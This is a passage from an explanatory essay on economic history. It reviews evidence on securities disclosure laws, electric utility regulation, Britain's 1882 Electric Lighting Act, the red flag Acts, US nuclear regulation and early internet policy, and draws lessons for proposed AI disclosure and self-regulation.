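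Agrawal followed companies that were already listed in financial directories and were 15 years old on average, so a company that never got permission to sell its first shares would not appear in his data. Mahoney and Mei (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Blue Sky Laws on Capital Formation*, looked for signs of that missing investment in the census of manufacturing, which recorded the buildings, machines, inventories and other assets of all manufacturers in each state every five years.

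By one estimate, manufacturing capital in states with blue sky laws was on average about 24% lower than it would have been without the laws. Business failures rose by 2.6 a year per 1,000 firms; the average in 1909 was about 9 per 1,000. The number of businesses did not measurably change.

Mahoney and Mei compared Kansas with a weighted average of states that had no law. The average had closely matched Kansas up to 1909, but by 1914 Kansas had 16% less manufacturing capital per person. When they repeated the comparison for 21 states that had no law at the time, none showed as large a gap relative to how closely its own average had matched it before. The average used for Kansas is an odd comparison, though, because Mississippi makes up half of it and Nevada a fifth.

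A more serious weakness of the national estimate is that the states that passed laws between 1911 and 1913 may already have been falling behind the others. By the paper's figures, they fell behind by about 18% in the five years to 1904, another 14% in the five years to 1909, and a further 16% in the five years to 1914, when the laws took effect. Mahoney and Mei treat the earlier gaps as chance, and the estimates are imprecise enough to allow that, but those gaps are about as large as the first effect credited to the laws. The gap grew by 1919, but by then war orders may have favoured the industrial states of the north-east, most of which passed their laws late. The rise in business failures is better evidence because failures had no clear trend before the laws.

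Both studies could still be right. Mining shares were notorious for fraud, so honest mining companies had the most to gain from a law against it. Officials were also more likely to approve a well-known company than a new one. Mahoney and Mei point out that an official would be blamed if investors lost money on shares he had approved, but not for a factory that was never built. FDA reviewers face the same incentive with new drugs.

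Stricter laws also raised the profits of small banks, which competed with securities salesmen for savings. Mahoney's earlier study, *The Origins of the Blue-Sky Laws*, found that progressive reformers had the most influence on whether a state passed a law, but small banks had more influence on how strict it was.

### The federal disclosure laws of 1933 and 1934

After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress rejected the Kansas approach. The Securities Act of 1933 required a company selling new securities to the public to register them and publish its accounts, but no federal official would judge whether they were a good investment. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and required companies listed on stock exchanges to publish regular accounts, tell shareholders before a vote what the directors were paid, and report insiders' share dealings.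 These were disclosure rules, although a company could not lawfully sell new securities until its registration took effect.

Thirty years later, Stigler (1964) asked in *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* whether investors had gained. He took large new issues of industrial shares from 1923–28 and 1949–55 and followed their prices for five years. He divided each price by the market average to remove the effect of booms and slumps. A figure of 100 in the table below means a new share kept pace with the market. The spread is the standard deviation of the results.

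| Years after issue | Average, 1923–28 issues | Average, 1949–55 issues | Spread, 1923–28 issues | Spread, 1949–55 issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 43.7 | 23.9 |
| 3 | 56.2 | 72.6 | 43.7 | 31.0 |
| 5 | 58.5 | 69.6 | 65.1 | 38.9 |

In both the 1920s and the 1950s, buyers of new shares lost almost a fifth of their money relative to the market in the first year. Stigler thought the first year mattered most. He attributed the better performance of the 1950s issues in later years largely to the earlier group's inclusion of companies launched in 1928, just before the Depression. He doubted that the SEC had saved investors a single dollar after counting its costs, and he guessed that registration might cost as much as 5% of the value of a new issue.

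Joel Seligman, a legal scholar who defends the disclosure laws, describes several faults in this study. Stigler ignored dividends and did not check whether the two groups of shares were equally sensitive to swings in the market. The economists Irwin Friend and Edward Herman corrected errors in his first figures and found that the later issues did better in all five years, though not always by a statistically significant margin.

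The fall in the spread is harder to dismiss. Friend and Herman thought it fell because better information had left investors with fewer surprises, while Stigler thought risky new companies had stopped selling shares. Companies less than three years old made 38 of the 53 issues in his sample from 1923–27, but only 6 of the 26 from 1949–54. Friend and Herman accepted that there were fewer risky issues, but argued that investors had avoided them because they could now see the risk. On either account, disclosure might have made the market for new companies smaller as well as safer.

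Simon (1989), in *The Effect of the 1933 Securities Act on Investor Information*, looked for the Act's effect where investors had found it hardest to learn about a company. She took into account whether the company had sold shares before and whether a third party had vetted the issue. Investors' forecasting errors were significantly smaller after the Act. Before it, buyers had already priced shares sensibly in the parts of the market where information was easy to get. We would expect this pattern from the lemons problem, because disclosure should help most where buyers have the least information.

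These studies compare years separated by the Depression, and Stigler's two periods also fall on either side of a world war. The accounting scholar George Benston tried to avoid this problem in 1973 by comparing companies on the New York Stock Exchange with one another. Many had published their sales figures before the 1934 Act required it, and others had not. Benston found no measurable benefit to investors in the companies that had to start publishing them. But nearly all the companies in both groups had already been publishing balance sheets and profits, so he was testing only the value of adding sales figures. The Act also covered both groups, so any gain in general confidence would have benefited both and not shown up in the comparison.

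Mahoney (2001), in *The Political Economy of the Securities Act of 1933*, argues that the Act also protected part of the banking industry. It forbids companies and their bankers to publicise a coming issue at certain times or through certain media, even though people describe it as a full-disclosure law. Leading investment banks had been trying to impose similar restrictions on sellers by contract but were struggling to enforce them by the late 1920s. Mahoney concludes that the Act reduced competition among investment banks.

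### The extension of 1964

The best evidence on disclosure comes from companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers rather than on an exchange. The 1934 Act had exempted many of them. In 1964 Congress extended the disclosure rules to over-the-counter companies with at least $1 million of assets and 750 shareholders. The shareholder threshold fell to 500 two years later.

Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jørgensen (2006) compared over-the-counter companies with similar ones on the exchanges, where the rules did not change. Some over-the-counter companies already published accounts because they had sold new securities since 1936. Another 240 were large enough for the new law to cover but had not been reporting to the SEC. Between January 1963, when the law was under discussion, and November 1965, when most companies had registered, shares in those 240 earned 11.5 to 22.1% more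 than shares in the matched companies.

Disclosure rules could bring in capital by reducing how much investors expect managers to divert to themselves. Suppose a company will have $110 to pay out next year, and investors want a 10% return. If they trust the managers completely, they will pay $100 for the company. If they expect the managers to divert $22 through excessive salaries or wasteful takeovers, they will pay only $88/1.1, or $80. A disclosure rule that cuts the expected diversion to $11 raises the price to $90, a gain of 12.5%. New investors still earn 10%, but the company can raise more money against the same $110.

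Greenstone and colleagues also examined share prices around the SEC's announcement that a company had begun to comply. In the ten weeks around the announcement, shares rose by about 3.5% more than expected, with no unusual movement in the weeks before or after. The dates varied with each company's financial year-end, so a general rise in over-the-counter shares does not explain the jump. But only about two thirds of the companies complied in this period, so some of the gain may reflect investors' relief that a particular company was willing to disclose its finances.

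The study measures the value of companies that already had hundreds of shareholders, not how much new capital they raised. The companies below the size limits were too few and too short-lived to support firm conclusions. Part of the gain may also have been a transfer from managers to shareholders. In the example, shareholders gain $10 today because managers will divert $11 less next year. Society is better off only if the diversion would have been wasteful, such as $11 of company money spent on an office that the manager valued at $5.

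### Why the securities studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies looked at different companies. Agrawal found gains among companies that investors already knew and partly distrusted, as did Greenstone and colleagues. Mahoney and Mei found losses when they counted companies that had yet to raise money, and Stigler saw fewer young companies selling shares. The companies Benston studied already disclosed so much that the law could add little. The oversight also differed, because state laws let an official veto a securities issue, while federal laws left that decision to investors.

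There is therefore reasonably good evidence that mandatory disclosure and liability for fraud raise the value of existing companies. The evidence that they bring in new companies is weaker. Agrawal found that more companies formed after the state laws, but Mahoney and Mei found no measurable change in the number of businesses, and none of the studies of the federal laws shows that disclosure brought more new companies to the market. The evidence is weakest for an official's power to refuse a securities issue, since Maine's companies did as well without it.

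### The analogy with AI disclosures

The AI Disclosures Project, a research programme at the Social Science Research Council, applies this history to AI. Its co-director, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, argues that AI companies should publish standard information about how they measure and control their systems. The project's *One Year Later* (O'Reilly, 2025) says that standard financial disclosures "enabled the development of robust securities markets". The project expects standard AI disclosures to increase trust and make adoption and innovation easier.

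The studies support the smaller claim that federal disclosure probably made a large market better informed and raised the value of companies about which investors knew little. It did not create the market, since American companies were already selling billions of dollars of new shares a year in the late 1920s. The 1964 evidence would support an AI disclosure rule most strongly for the companies that tell outsiders the least. If the leading companies already publish most of what a rule would require, Benston's result is the better guide.

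In O'Reilly's account of accounting standards, accountants after the 1929 crash standardised methods that businesses had been using for centuries, and Congress left them to fill in the details. The profession did not settle on its present standard-setting body until 1973. AI companies have no comparable stock of shared methods. The project admits that it "didn't get very far initially" in finding a standard language for such a new technology. It has since turned to the logs and monitoring data that companies already collect for their own use, which is closer to what the accountants did.

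Financial disclosure also works because its readers can act on it. Shareholders can sell, vote against the directors or sue, and they all care about the same thing, money. Many AI customers could also leave a supplier they distrust, but someone harmed by another person's use of a model has no such option. A published report helps those people only if a court, regulator or journalist acts on it.

In *FDR's lesson for AI regulation*, Gruver (2026) draws a different conclusion from the same laws. He praises the 1934 Act for letting the financial industry police itself under the SEC's supervision, and wants Congress to let the AI industry do the same. He says American capital markets have flourished under this system while Europe's have struggled under central control. That comparison doesn't show much, because the United States and Europe differ in many other ways, including their pension systems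 and the size of their home markets.

Stigler's article contains a warning about self-regulation. In 1964 the New York Stock Exchange still made all its members charge the same minimum commissions, and Stigler called it a cartel. He thought competition over commissions would help investors more than anything the SEC had done. The fixed rates lasted until 1975. Gruver wants strong legal safeguards against cartels, and the exchange's history suggests those safeguards would need to cover prices from the start.

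### The electricity companies' bargain

Electricity companies had a different reason to want oversight. In the early days, American cities controlled them through franchises, permits to run wires along the streets. A city could grant a franchise to a rival, demand lower prices or refuse to renew a company's franchise. Many city councils were corrupt, and a company that had already built its power station could not take it elsewhere.

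In 1898 Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electricity company, proposed to the industry that each company get a territory to itself in return for letting a state commission control its prices. The commission would normally let a company charge enough to cover its running costs and a fair return on its capital. For example, a company with running costs of $1.3 million a year, capital of $10 million and an allowed return of 7% could collect $2 million a year from its customers.

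In 1907, New York and Wisconsin set up commissions to regulate electric utilities, and by 1914, 27 states had done so (Taggart 1982, *Effects of Regulation on Utility Financing*). The companies hoped to borrow at lower interest rates once a state had promised them a fair return and no competitors.

Hausman and Neufeld (2003), in *The Market for Capital and the Origins of State Regulation*, used data on individual companies' bonds from 1910 to 1919 and found that state regulation lowered electric utilities' borrowing costs, but only slightly. They also found that utilities produced more electricity in states with regulation than in states without it.

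This is direct evidence that oversight can reduce the cost of capital. The finding on output is less secure. Neufeld (2008), in *Corruption, Quasi-Rents, and the Regulation of Electric Utilities*, found that states with more generating capacity per person adopted regulation earlier, so some of the higher output in regulated states may predate the commissions.

Taggart found that electricity companies in regulated states came to rely more on bonds and preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders receive anything. One explanation is that regulation made their income steadier, so they could safely promise fixed payments. Another is that they took on heavy fixed payments to force commissions to choose between raising prices and letting them go bankrupt. In states that set up commissions between 1912 and 1917, prices rose before borrowing did, which Taggart thinks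 fits the first explanation better. He could not rule out the second for the five states that set up commissions between 1917 and 1922.

### Who gained from state regulation

In 1978 the economist Gregg Jarrell argued that state commissions served the electric companies. He found that states that set up commissions between 1912 and 1917 had significantly lower electricity prices in 1912 than states that still had none in 1917, and that the gap had narrowed significantly by 1917. If commissions had been created to protect customers, the states with the highest prices should have wanted them most. Jarrell concluded that companies had sought regulation where competition was hurting them.

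Neufeld offers another explanation, based on the danger that a government will force prices down once a company has built its plant. The company repays its investors from what the plant earns above its running costs, which economists call a quasi-rent. City politicians can take that income by demanding bribes or forcing price cuts. States where companies had more of this income to lose regulated sooner. Neufeld finds that protecting sunk investments explains the pattern of adoption better than creating monopoly profits does.

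On this reading, the price rises that Jarrell found might have been necessary, because city politicians had forced prices too low to pay for the next power station. If regulation protected investors from the cities, companies should have used the extra money to build more, whereas if it protected investors from competition, companies could have kept prices high and built less.

Thomas Lyon and Nathan Wilson tested this in 2012 with data on generating capacity from 1902 to 1937. Knowledge Problem's *Continuing Debate over the Economic Origins of Electric Utility Regulation* summarises their finding that private companies under state regulation invested less than others, after adjusting for existing capacity per person. Lyon and Wilson concluded that any protection against the cities mattered less than the companies' influence over the commissions.

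Lyon and Wilson's finding does not contradict Neufeld's, because he explains why states adopted regulation and they measure what happened next. Companies may well have asked for protection from corrupt councils and then enjoyed the lack of competition. The finding is harder to reconcile with the higher output that Hausman and Neufeld found. Companies in regulated states may have used their existing plants more heavily, or the results may differ because the bond study stops in 1919 and the investment study continues into the Depression. Lyon and Wilson test more directly whether oversight brought in capital, and they find that it did not, although their data are limited.

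### Growth under a monopoly

Lenders may charge a regulated monopoly less interest simply because its customers cannot leave, so a fall in borrowing costs is poor evidence that oversight has made a market work better. In the earlier example, suppose half of the company's $10 million of capital comes from bonds, and regulation cuts the interest rate on them by half a percentage point. The company saves $25,000 a year, or 1.25% of its revenue. If having no rivals also lets it raise prices by 3% without losing sales, its customers pay an extra $60,000 a year.

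Rising electricity sales are also not enough to establish whether oversight brought in capital, because a protected power company would have grown quickly under almost any rules. American power stations generated more than ten times as much electricity in 1927 as in 1907, while better steam turbines were cutting costs and factories were replacing their steam engines with electric motors.

There was a reasonable case for the monopoly itself. Two companies running wires down the same street duplicate an expensive network, so a single supplier can be cheaper if someone controls its prices. But that argument depends on the high fixed cost of the wires, so it doesn't justify protecting companies from competition in an industry where customers can easily use several suppliers.

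The bargain also protected investors less than they may have supposed. During the 1920s, holding companies bought up local electricity companies across many states and borrowed heavily against the local companies' profits. State commissions regulated the local companies but had little power over the holding companies. Insull's own holding companies collapsed in 1932, and many thousands of small investors lost their savings. Wisconsin had strengthened its commission's control over utilities' finances in 1931, and other states began to examine bond issues more closely. In 1935, twenty-eight years after the first state commissions had promised investors a safer industry, Congress gave the SEC power to break up the holding companies.

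## When rules held an industry back in British electricity, road vehicles and nuclear power

American states offered electricity companies a protected territory and a fair return. In Britain, an act of Parliament let town councils refuse companies a licence, and those that got one could be forced to sell after 21 years. Sceptics of early regulation cite this law, along with the British "red flag" rules for road vehicles and the American regulation of nuclear power, as cases where oversight held a technology back.

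### The Electric Lighting Act of 1882

Electric street lights first caused a sensation in Paris and London in 1878, and investors were rushing into the business when Parliament passed the Electric Lighting Act in August 1882. MPs were thinking of the gas companies, which had long exploited their local monopolies. *The False Start* (Kennedy and Delargy, 2025) explains that Parliament expected town councils to supply electricity eventually. A private company could do so in the meantime, but after 21 years the council could buy it, however profitable it had become, for the second-hand value of its equipment, which critics called a "scrap metal" valuation.

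The Commons had first settled on 15 years. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, shows members arguing over a Lords amendment that raised the term to 21. Mr Dillwyn, the member for Swansea, thought even 15 years far too long, since the science of electric lighting was younger than that. Joseph Chamberlain, the minister in charge of the bill, replied that he had expected only small experiments when he proposed 15 years, but that installations costing hundreds of thousands of pounds had become likely in the few months since. Both men had a point, because the technology was changing too fast to justify a long monopoly, but power stations were too expensive to build for a short one.

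Suppose a power station costs £100,000 and after 21 years would still be worth that much as a business, but only £20,000 as second-hand equipment. For investors who want 7% a year, losing £80,000 in 21 years is equivalent to losing about £19,000 today. If the company builds another such station in its fifteenth year, only six years remain, and the same loss is equivalent to losing £53,000 on the day it builds. The clause therefore discouraged expansion even more than it discouraged starting up.

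Councils could also block a company from the start. The Act let them refuse permission but did not require them to supply electricity themselves, so a cautious council could wait. Some London councils demanded large deposits from applicants. When the companies complained in April 1883, Chamberlain defended the deposits as a way to keep out "speculators" with no ability or means. By 1886 only one company authorised under the Act had begun to supply electricity, according to *Repeated Regulatory Failures, Electric Utilities in the UK, 1882-1934* (van der Werf, 2003).

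In November 1884 a larger delegation asked Chamberlain for a term of 42 years and a fairer purchase price. He started work on a new bill, but Parliament did not pass it until August 1888. The amended Act doubled the term to 42 years, improved the purchase terms and let the Board of Trade overrule a council that refused consent. In the example, the longer term alone would cut the loss on the first station from £19,000 to under £5,000. Hundreds of suppliers started up under the new terms.

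### The share crash of 1882

Kennedy and Delargy agree that the Act inhibited investment, but they blame a financial scandal more. In 1882, 39 electrical ventures raised £2.2 million from the public in London, while Thomas Edison raised only about £370,000 before 1886. Roughly half of the London money went to Anglo-American Brush, which sold a street lighting system, and to smaller companies that had bought local rights to use it.

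In August 1882 Brush's directors paid out the money from those rights as a special dividend of 100%, with bonuses for themselves. They had assured shareholders that the company still had ample reserves, but these were shares in the smaller companies, counted at face value. In December the directors demanded more money from shareholders to repay undisclosed bank loans. The share price collapsed, and by the end of 1885 all but one of the smaller companies had gone into liquidation. Investors now distrusted every electrical company, and equipment makers had no money to improve their products.

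*Shorting the Future* (2020), an earlier paper by the same two historians, found that regulation had an "imperceptible impact" on the events of 1882. It notes that compulsory purchase clauses were already common in Britain, and that Germans later considered 21 years of secure ownership appropriate.

The Act and the dividend came in the same month, so their timing cannot tell their effects apart. Kennedy and Delargy's figures on share issues offer a better test, because the Act governed companies that supplied electricity but did not govern companies that made equipment. The table gives the money raised each year by companies launched after 1882:

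| Year | Supply companies | Equipment companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1883 | £50,000 | £34,000 |
| 1884 | £1,000 | £45,000 |
| 1885 | £15,000 | £35,000 |
| 1886 | £60,000 | £6,000 |
| 1887 | £561,000 | £28,000 |
| 1888 | £434,000 | £311,000 |

Money for supply companies rose ninefold in 1887, when investors could see that Parliament was going to relax the Act, while new equipment companies still raised very little. If distrust had been the only obstacle, both groups should have recovered at about the same time. The difference suggests that the Act had been holding supply back. The comparison is imperfect because Brush was itself an equipment maker, and its disgrace may have hurt equipment companies for longer. Still, Kennedy and Delargy seem to slightly understate the harm the Act did.

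The crash is also poor evidence against oversight in general. Brush's directors had misled shareholders about the company's reserves and debts, the kind of conduct that the American disclosure laws of the 1930s addressed. Weak rules for company directors hurt British electricity, as did the strict rules for power stations.

### Wires over the roofs

Some companies ignored the Act. Councils could obstruct them only through control of the streets, so a company could avoid this by running its wires over the roofs. Two engineers in Liverpool did so from 1883, supplying hotels, theatres and homes. The city bought their company in 1896 for £405,000, which gave shareholders a return of 9.3% a year. Robert Hammond, an engineer who sold Brush's system, helped start similar companies in three towns on the south coast. Kennedy and Delargy suspect that other entrepreneurs were simply too timid.

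Legal restrictions are another possible explanation, besides timidity. A company that is not allowed to dig up streets has trouble growing, and van der Werf found that unauthorised suppliers tended to stay small. The Liverpool company issued no new shares between 1883 and 1887. After Parliament relaxed the law, the company applied for permission to lay cables under the streets.

Kennedy and Delargy examined 17 private companies that councils bought before 1914. Councils used compulsory purchase against only one, in Winchester, and investors in the 17 companies earned an average return of 11.1% a year. Kennedy and Delargy conclude that investors' fears of compulsory purchase were "badly misguided".

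These figures can't show that the 1882 terms were harmless, because at least 12 of the 17 companies were formed after Parliament had changed those terms. The four that were certainly formed before the change earned 2.7%, 4.3%, 9.3% and 12.4% a year. Councils had bought all four by 1899, before any 21-year term could have run out, so the original scrap-metal clause was never applied to them. The list also leaves out any company that the clause deterred from starting.

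The standard story is therefore partly right. For about five years, the Act was one of two serious obstacles to public electricity supply, though some firms found a way around it. The industry's excuses are also suspect. One failed company blamed its collapse on the Board of Trade, although its director admitted that he could not explain the difference between series and parallel wiring.

The most lasting harm came from a part of the law that Parliament did not fix in 1888. Because councils approved suppliers, each supplier usually served a single council's area. This suited the direct current of the 1880s, which engineers could not send far without heavy losses. Alternating current soon made it cheaper to serve a whole region from a few large stations, but by then Britain had a patchwork of small monopolies with different currents, voltages and frequencies. Van der Werf's data for 1919 include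 296 of these monopolies. Many councils did not want to depend on a larger neighbour for power. Parliament did not create a national grid until the 1920s, which makes this one of the clearest cases of lock-in.

### Tolls and the early steam carriages

The British Locomotive Acts are the most common example used to warn against early regulation. The Act of 1865 required a person with a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead of any self-propelled vehicle on a public road. AEI's *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025) cites the Act to argue against rushing to regulate AI. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* reports a common view that the Acts delayed the British car industry by three decades, but notes in a footnote that proving this is beyond its scope.

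Steam carriages had come and gone long before the red flag rule. In the 1830s inventors such as Walter Hancock ran passenger services on English roads, sometimes at more than 10 miles per hour. The local trusts that maintained the main roads disliked the carriages and set very high tolls for them. On the road from Liverpool to Prescot the toll for a steam carriage was £2 8s, twelve times that for a stagecoach. A Commons committee recommended fairer tolls in 1831, but the reform failed in the House of Lords. The carriages also faced competition from railways, which offered faster travel on smooth track, while rough roads badly damaged the carriages' boilers and wheels. Tolls were a form of regulation, so regulation may well have helped to end the use of steam carriages, but it came from local trusts a generation before the Locomotive Acts.

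Parliament passed the first of these Acts, the *Locomotive Act 1861*, because it expected road engines to spread. The preamble says that their use "is likely to become common". By then most of them were heavy traction engines that hauled loads or powered farm machinery. The Act was liberal in some respects, tying their tolls to those for horse-drawn vehicles and allowing speeds of 10 miles per hour on open roads and 5 in towns.

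### The red flag and the motor car

The 1865 Act cut the limits to 4 miles per hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required a crew of three. The engines were dangerous. Some were nine feet wide on twelve-foot lanes, and there had already been fatal accidents. The claim that railway companies and carriage operators lobbied for the Act rests on thin evidence. Some engine owners also wanted a new law. In Hansard's *Second Reading*, one of them complained that existing rules let engines travel only between midnight and six in the morning, which made them almost useless on farms.

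A bill of 1871 would have abolished the flag and doubled the speed limits. Hansard records that in 1877 an MP called the flag useless and said a committee had heard evidence that it frightened horses. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878, eighteen years before the better-known reform of 1896, but someone still had to walk 20 yards ahead and the speed limits remained. Local authorities could also ban engines from the roads for up to eight hours a day.

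The rules certainly hampered traction engines. The Earl of Ancaster, who had used them on his farmland for 20 years, told a parliamentary committee that the law kept him from using them as much as he wished, according to *Traction engine usage* (2021). The rules also ended a small trade in light steam carriages, which a few rich enthusiasts had bought around 1860. That trade might not have grown much anyway. In France, Amédée Bollée built much faster steam carriages in the 1870s but found few buyers.

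Petrol cars are the strongest part of the case against the Acts. The 1865 Act covered vehicles moved by steam "or any other than Animal Power", so it applied to light cars, which had not yet been invented. Few people would buy a car they could legally drive only at walking pace. In January 1896 a constable in Kent saw William Arnold driving an imported Benz at about 8 miles per hour with nobody walking in front. Arnold had to pay more than £4 in fines and costs, according to Motor Sport's *Red Flag* (2014).

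But French companies did not begin selling petrol cars in any number until about 1891, and Parliament exempted vehicles under three tons in August 1896, with a speed limit of 14 miles per hour. The law therefore held back a working product for five or six years. The delay hurt the first British car makers, but a large industry still developed and made up much of the lost ground. By 1913 British manufacturers were building about 34,000 vehicles a year, compared with about 45,000 in France and considerably fewer in Germany, which had never had a national red flag law.

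AEI adds that the Acts caused accidents after their repeal, because people had never learned to keep out of the way of fast vehicles. This is possible, but AEI gives no figures, and pedestrians in countries without the rule also had to learn.

### One agency to promote and police nuclear power

Britain's electricity and car industries recovered once Parliament changed the rules. American nuclear power did not recover, for reasons that are harder to work out. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors. It told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it, much as it had asked the Aeronautics Branch to promote and regulate flying.

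The conflict appeared within two years. A group of utilities wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, near Detroit. The AEC's own committee of safety experts advised that nobody yet knew enough to be sure it would be safe there. The AEC issued a construction permit anyway and tried to keep the committee's report secret. In 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted, but nobody was hurt.

Companies also feared lawsuits. A 1957 study for the AEC estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. The Price-Anderson Act, passed the same year, added $500 million of government cover and limited victims' total claims to $560 million, or 8% of the estimated property damage. The Act probably enlarged the market, because reactor makers had said they would not continue without protection,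 but it did so by leaving people living near reactors with most of the risk of a very large accident. It also corrected a weakness in oversight by requiring the safety committee to review every power reactor and publish its advice.

Reactor orders boomed in the mid-1960s. By 1968 manufacturers were selling reactors about six times as large as the biggest one in operation, and the AEC was still judging designs case by case with few written standards. In 1971 the emergency cooling system failed in a series of small-scale tests because the water did not reach the model core. The AEC held public hearings on the problem from 1972, and some of its own experts testified that they doubted its safety rules. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC, gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and moved the promotion of nuclear power elsewhere.

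### Why American reactors became so expensive

In a 2016 paper in *Energy Policy*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus collected the construction costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. American reactors started in the late 1960s cost roughly $600 to $900 per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars. Those started in the early 1970s and finished before 1979 cost $1,800 to $2,500. Most American reactors finished after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 cost $3,000 to $6,000. In South Korea, however, costs fell by about half over almost four decades, so nuclear technology does not make rising costs inevitable.

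Other researchers criticised this study for relying on Korean figures that nobody had independently audited, and for leaving out interest during construction, which matters a great deal when rules cause delay. If a company spends $1 billion evenly over the construction period and pays 10% interest, the finished plant costs about $1.22 billion if construction takes five years and about $1.59 billion if it takes ten.

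The physicist Bernard Cohen put most of the blame on regulators. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) he calculated that new requirements in the 1970s had increased the steel in a typical plant by 41%, the concrete by 27% and the piping by 50%. Regulators often changed the rules while a plant was under construction, so workers had to tear out finished work or wait for new drawings. Cohen estimated that all this had quadrupled the cost of a plant after inflation.

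However, building any large power station was becoming more expensive at the time. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff compared nuclear and coal plants completed between 1971 and 1978. After inflation, the cost per kilowatt rose by 142% for nuclear plants and by 68% for coal plants. Coal plants faced new pollution rules of their own, so the difference between the two increases doesn't isolate the effect of nuclear regulation. But the rise in coal costs suggests that some of the increase in nuclear costs had causes common to both industries.

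Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020, *Joule*) broke costs down by component and found that "soft" costs, such as engineering and the supervision of workers, accounted for more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules contributed, since each change to them needs engineers and inspectors, but so did poor productivity on building sites. The cost of the containment building, which holds in radiation after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the increase.

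Two plants of about the same size show how much management and local politics mattered under the same national regulator. The second reactor at St. Lucie in Florida began operating in 1983, six years after construction began, and cost about $1.4 billion. Shoreham, on Long Island, cost about $5.5 billion. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required evacuation plans, and the county decided that no plan could work. Shoreham closed in 1989 without ever supplying power commercially. Local opposition is a better explanation for the closure than for the high cost, because Shoreham's owner had also managed the project badly.

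France chose a few standard designs and had one state-owned company build them repeatedly. American utilities ordered from several manufacturers and customised their plants, so regulators faced new problems each time. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel compared French and American reactors in 2015 and found that repeating a design lowered costs, while introducing a new one raised them. Even in France, later and larger designs cost more than the first ones.

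### Too much regulation or too little

Critics of the NRC think regulation made a safe technology unaffordable in the United States. Cohen's figures on materials and rebuilding support them, as does the South Korean record. On this view, the harm went well beyond the industry, because utilities burned coal instead and the smoke killed many people every year.

The other reading is that early regulation was too weak. If the AEC had demanded tests and standard designs in the early 1960s, it could have settled many safety questions before utilities ordered dozens of large reactors. Instead, regulators had to settle them in the 1970s, after utilities had spent billions of dollars on construction. The AEC's secrecy also gave opponents good reason to distrust its assurances, so they fought individual plants in hearings and in court.

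The accident at Three Mile Island supports this second reading. In 1977 a valve stuck open at a similar reactor in Ohio, and the operators mistakenly cut off cooling water. Nobody warned the staff at Three Mile Island, who made the same mistake eighteen months later. The presidential commission on the accident found that the NRC still sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety, so splitting the AEC had not fully changed the regulators' habits.

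Both readings probably overstate the effect of regulation. Electricity demand had been growing by about 7% a year, but growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, just as interest rates were rising. Utilities later cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978. Orders had collapsed well before Three Mile Island, and utilities were also cancelling coal plants.

France's experience suggests that a nuclear industry can grow without an independent regulator. The country built more than 50 reactors in about two decades while its nuclear inspectors worked inside the ministry of industry, and the inspectors did not become a fully independent authority until 2006. South Korea also built reactors cheaply under a government committed to nuclear power, although in 2012 and 2013 investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of parts. A regulator's lack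 of independence seems to harm an industry most where opponents can use hearings, courts and local governments to stop individual projects, as they could in the United States.

### What made the rules harmful

Applying one rule to a whole country was risky when nobody knew what the industry would look like. Kennedy and Delargy point out that American and German cities set their own terms for electricity, so a city could copy whatever worked elsewhere. Britain's Act applied the same purchase clause everywhere, so no town could show what better terms could achieve. France's uniform reactors did not cause the same trouble because the French had started with an American design already in use, and uniformity helped them repeat what worked.

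Rules also did more harm when they put at risk money that investors had already spent. A car maker who disliked the speed limit in 1890 could build bicycles instead, but a utility with a half-built reactor had to pay for whatever the regulator required next or lose its investment. Giving existing plants a fixed period to comply, or applying new requirements only to new plants, would reduce that risk but leave known hazards in place for longer.

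Some of the bodies that made these decisions had conflicts of interest, which could affect their judgment even if no one was corrupt. Many British councils owned the local gasworks, so an electricity company had to ask a competitor for permission to start, and refusing protected the council's income. The AEC had to judge the safety of reactors whose success it was also supposed to secure, so admitting doubts about a reactor would have made it look as if it was failing at half of its job.

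Review dates do not always fix old rules. The red flag law of 1865 in effect had one, because by 1902 it was a temporary law that Parliament renewed every year in a single bill with more than 30 others. Hansard shows that one MP called it "legislative lumber", and Arthur Balfour, the prime minister, replied that the House had no time to examine each Act. The Price-Anderson Act also had an expiry date, at first of ten years, but Congress debated its renewal separately. In 1966 Congress made it easier for victims of a serious accident to claim. In 1975 it began to replace the government's cover with a fund that reactor owners would pay into after an accident.

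## Digital markets with and without early oversight

Early rules delayed Britain's electricity companies and car makers, so a government might do better to leave a new market alone until it has grown. The United States came close to that with the commercial internet in the 1990s. The European Union did the opposite with personal data in 2018. Britain, and later the United States, tried new ways of supervising financial technology.

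### How America left the internet alone

In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory message. Prodigy removed offensive posts from its message boards, which in the court's view made it a publisher. A rival that screened nothing had won a similar case in 1991, so the safest course for a website was to leave everything up.

Congress reversed this in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Courts may not treat a website as "the publisher or speaker" of material that someone else provides, and a site may remove posts it considers objectionable without becoming liable for the rest. The protection does not cover federal crimes or copyright. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that a site keeps its protection even if it knowingly leaves up a defamatory post.

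In July 1997 the Clinton administration published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which said that the private sector should lead, that governments should avoid undue restrictions on online trade, and that any necessary rules should be simple, predictable and few. The framework was a policy statement, not a law, but Congress took a similar approach in 1998 when it banned new taxes on internet access.

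Section 230 could matter to a young company because lawsuits over users' posts can be expensive to defend. Suppose a site carries a million posts a day, one post in a million leads to a lawsuit, and each lawsuit costs $50,000 to defend. The site would spend about $18 million a year on lawyers even if it won every case.

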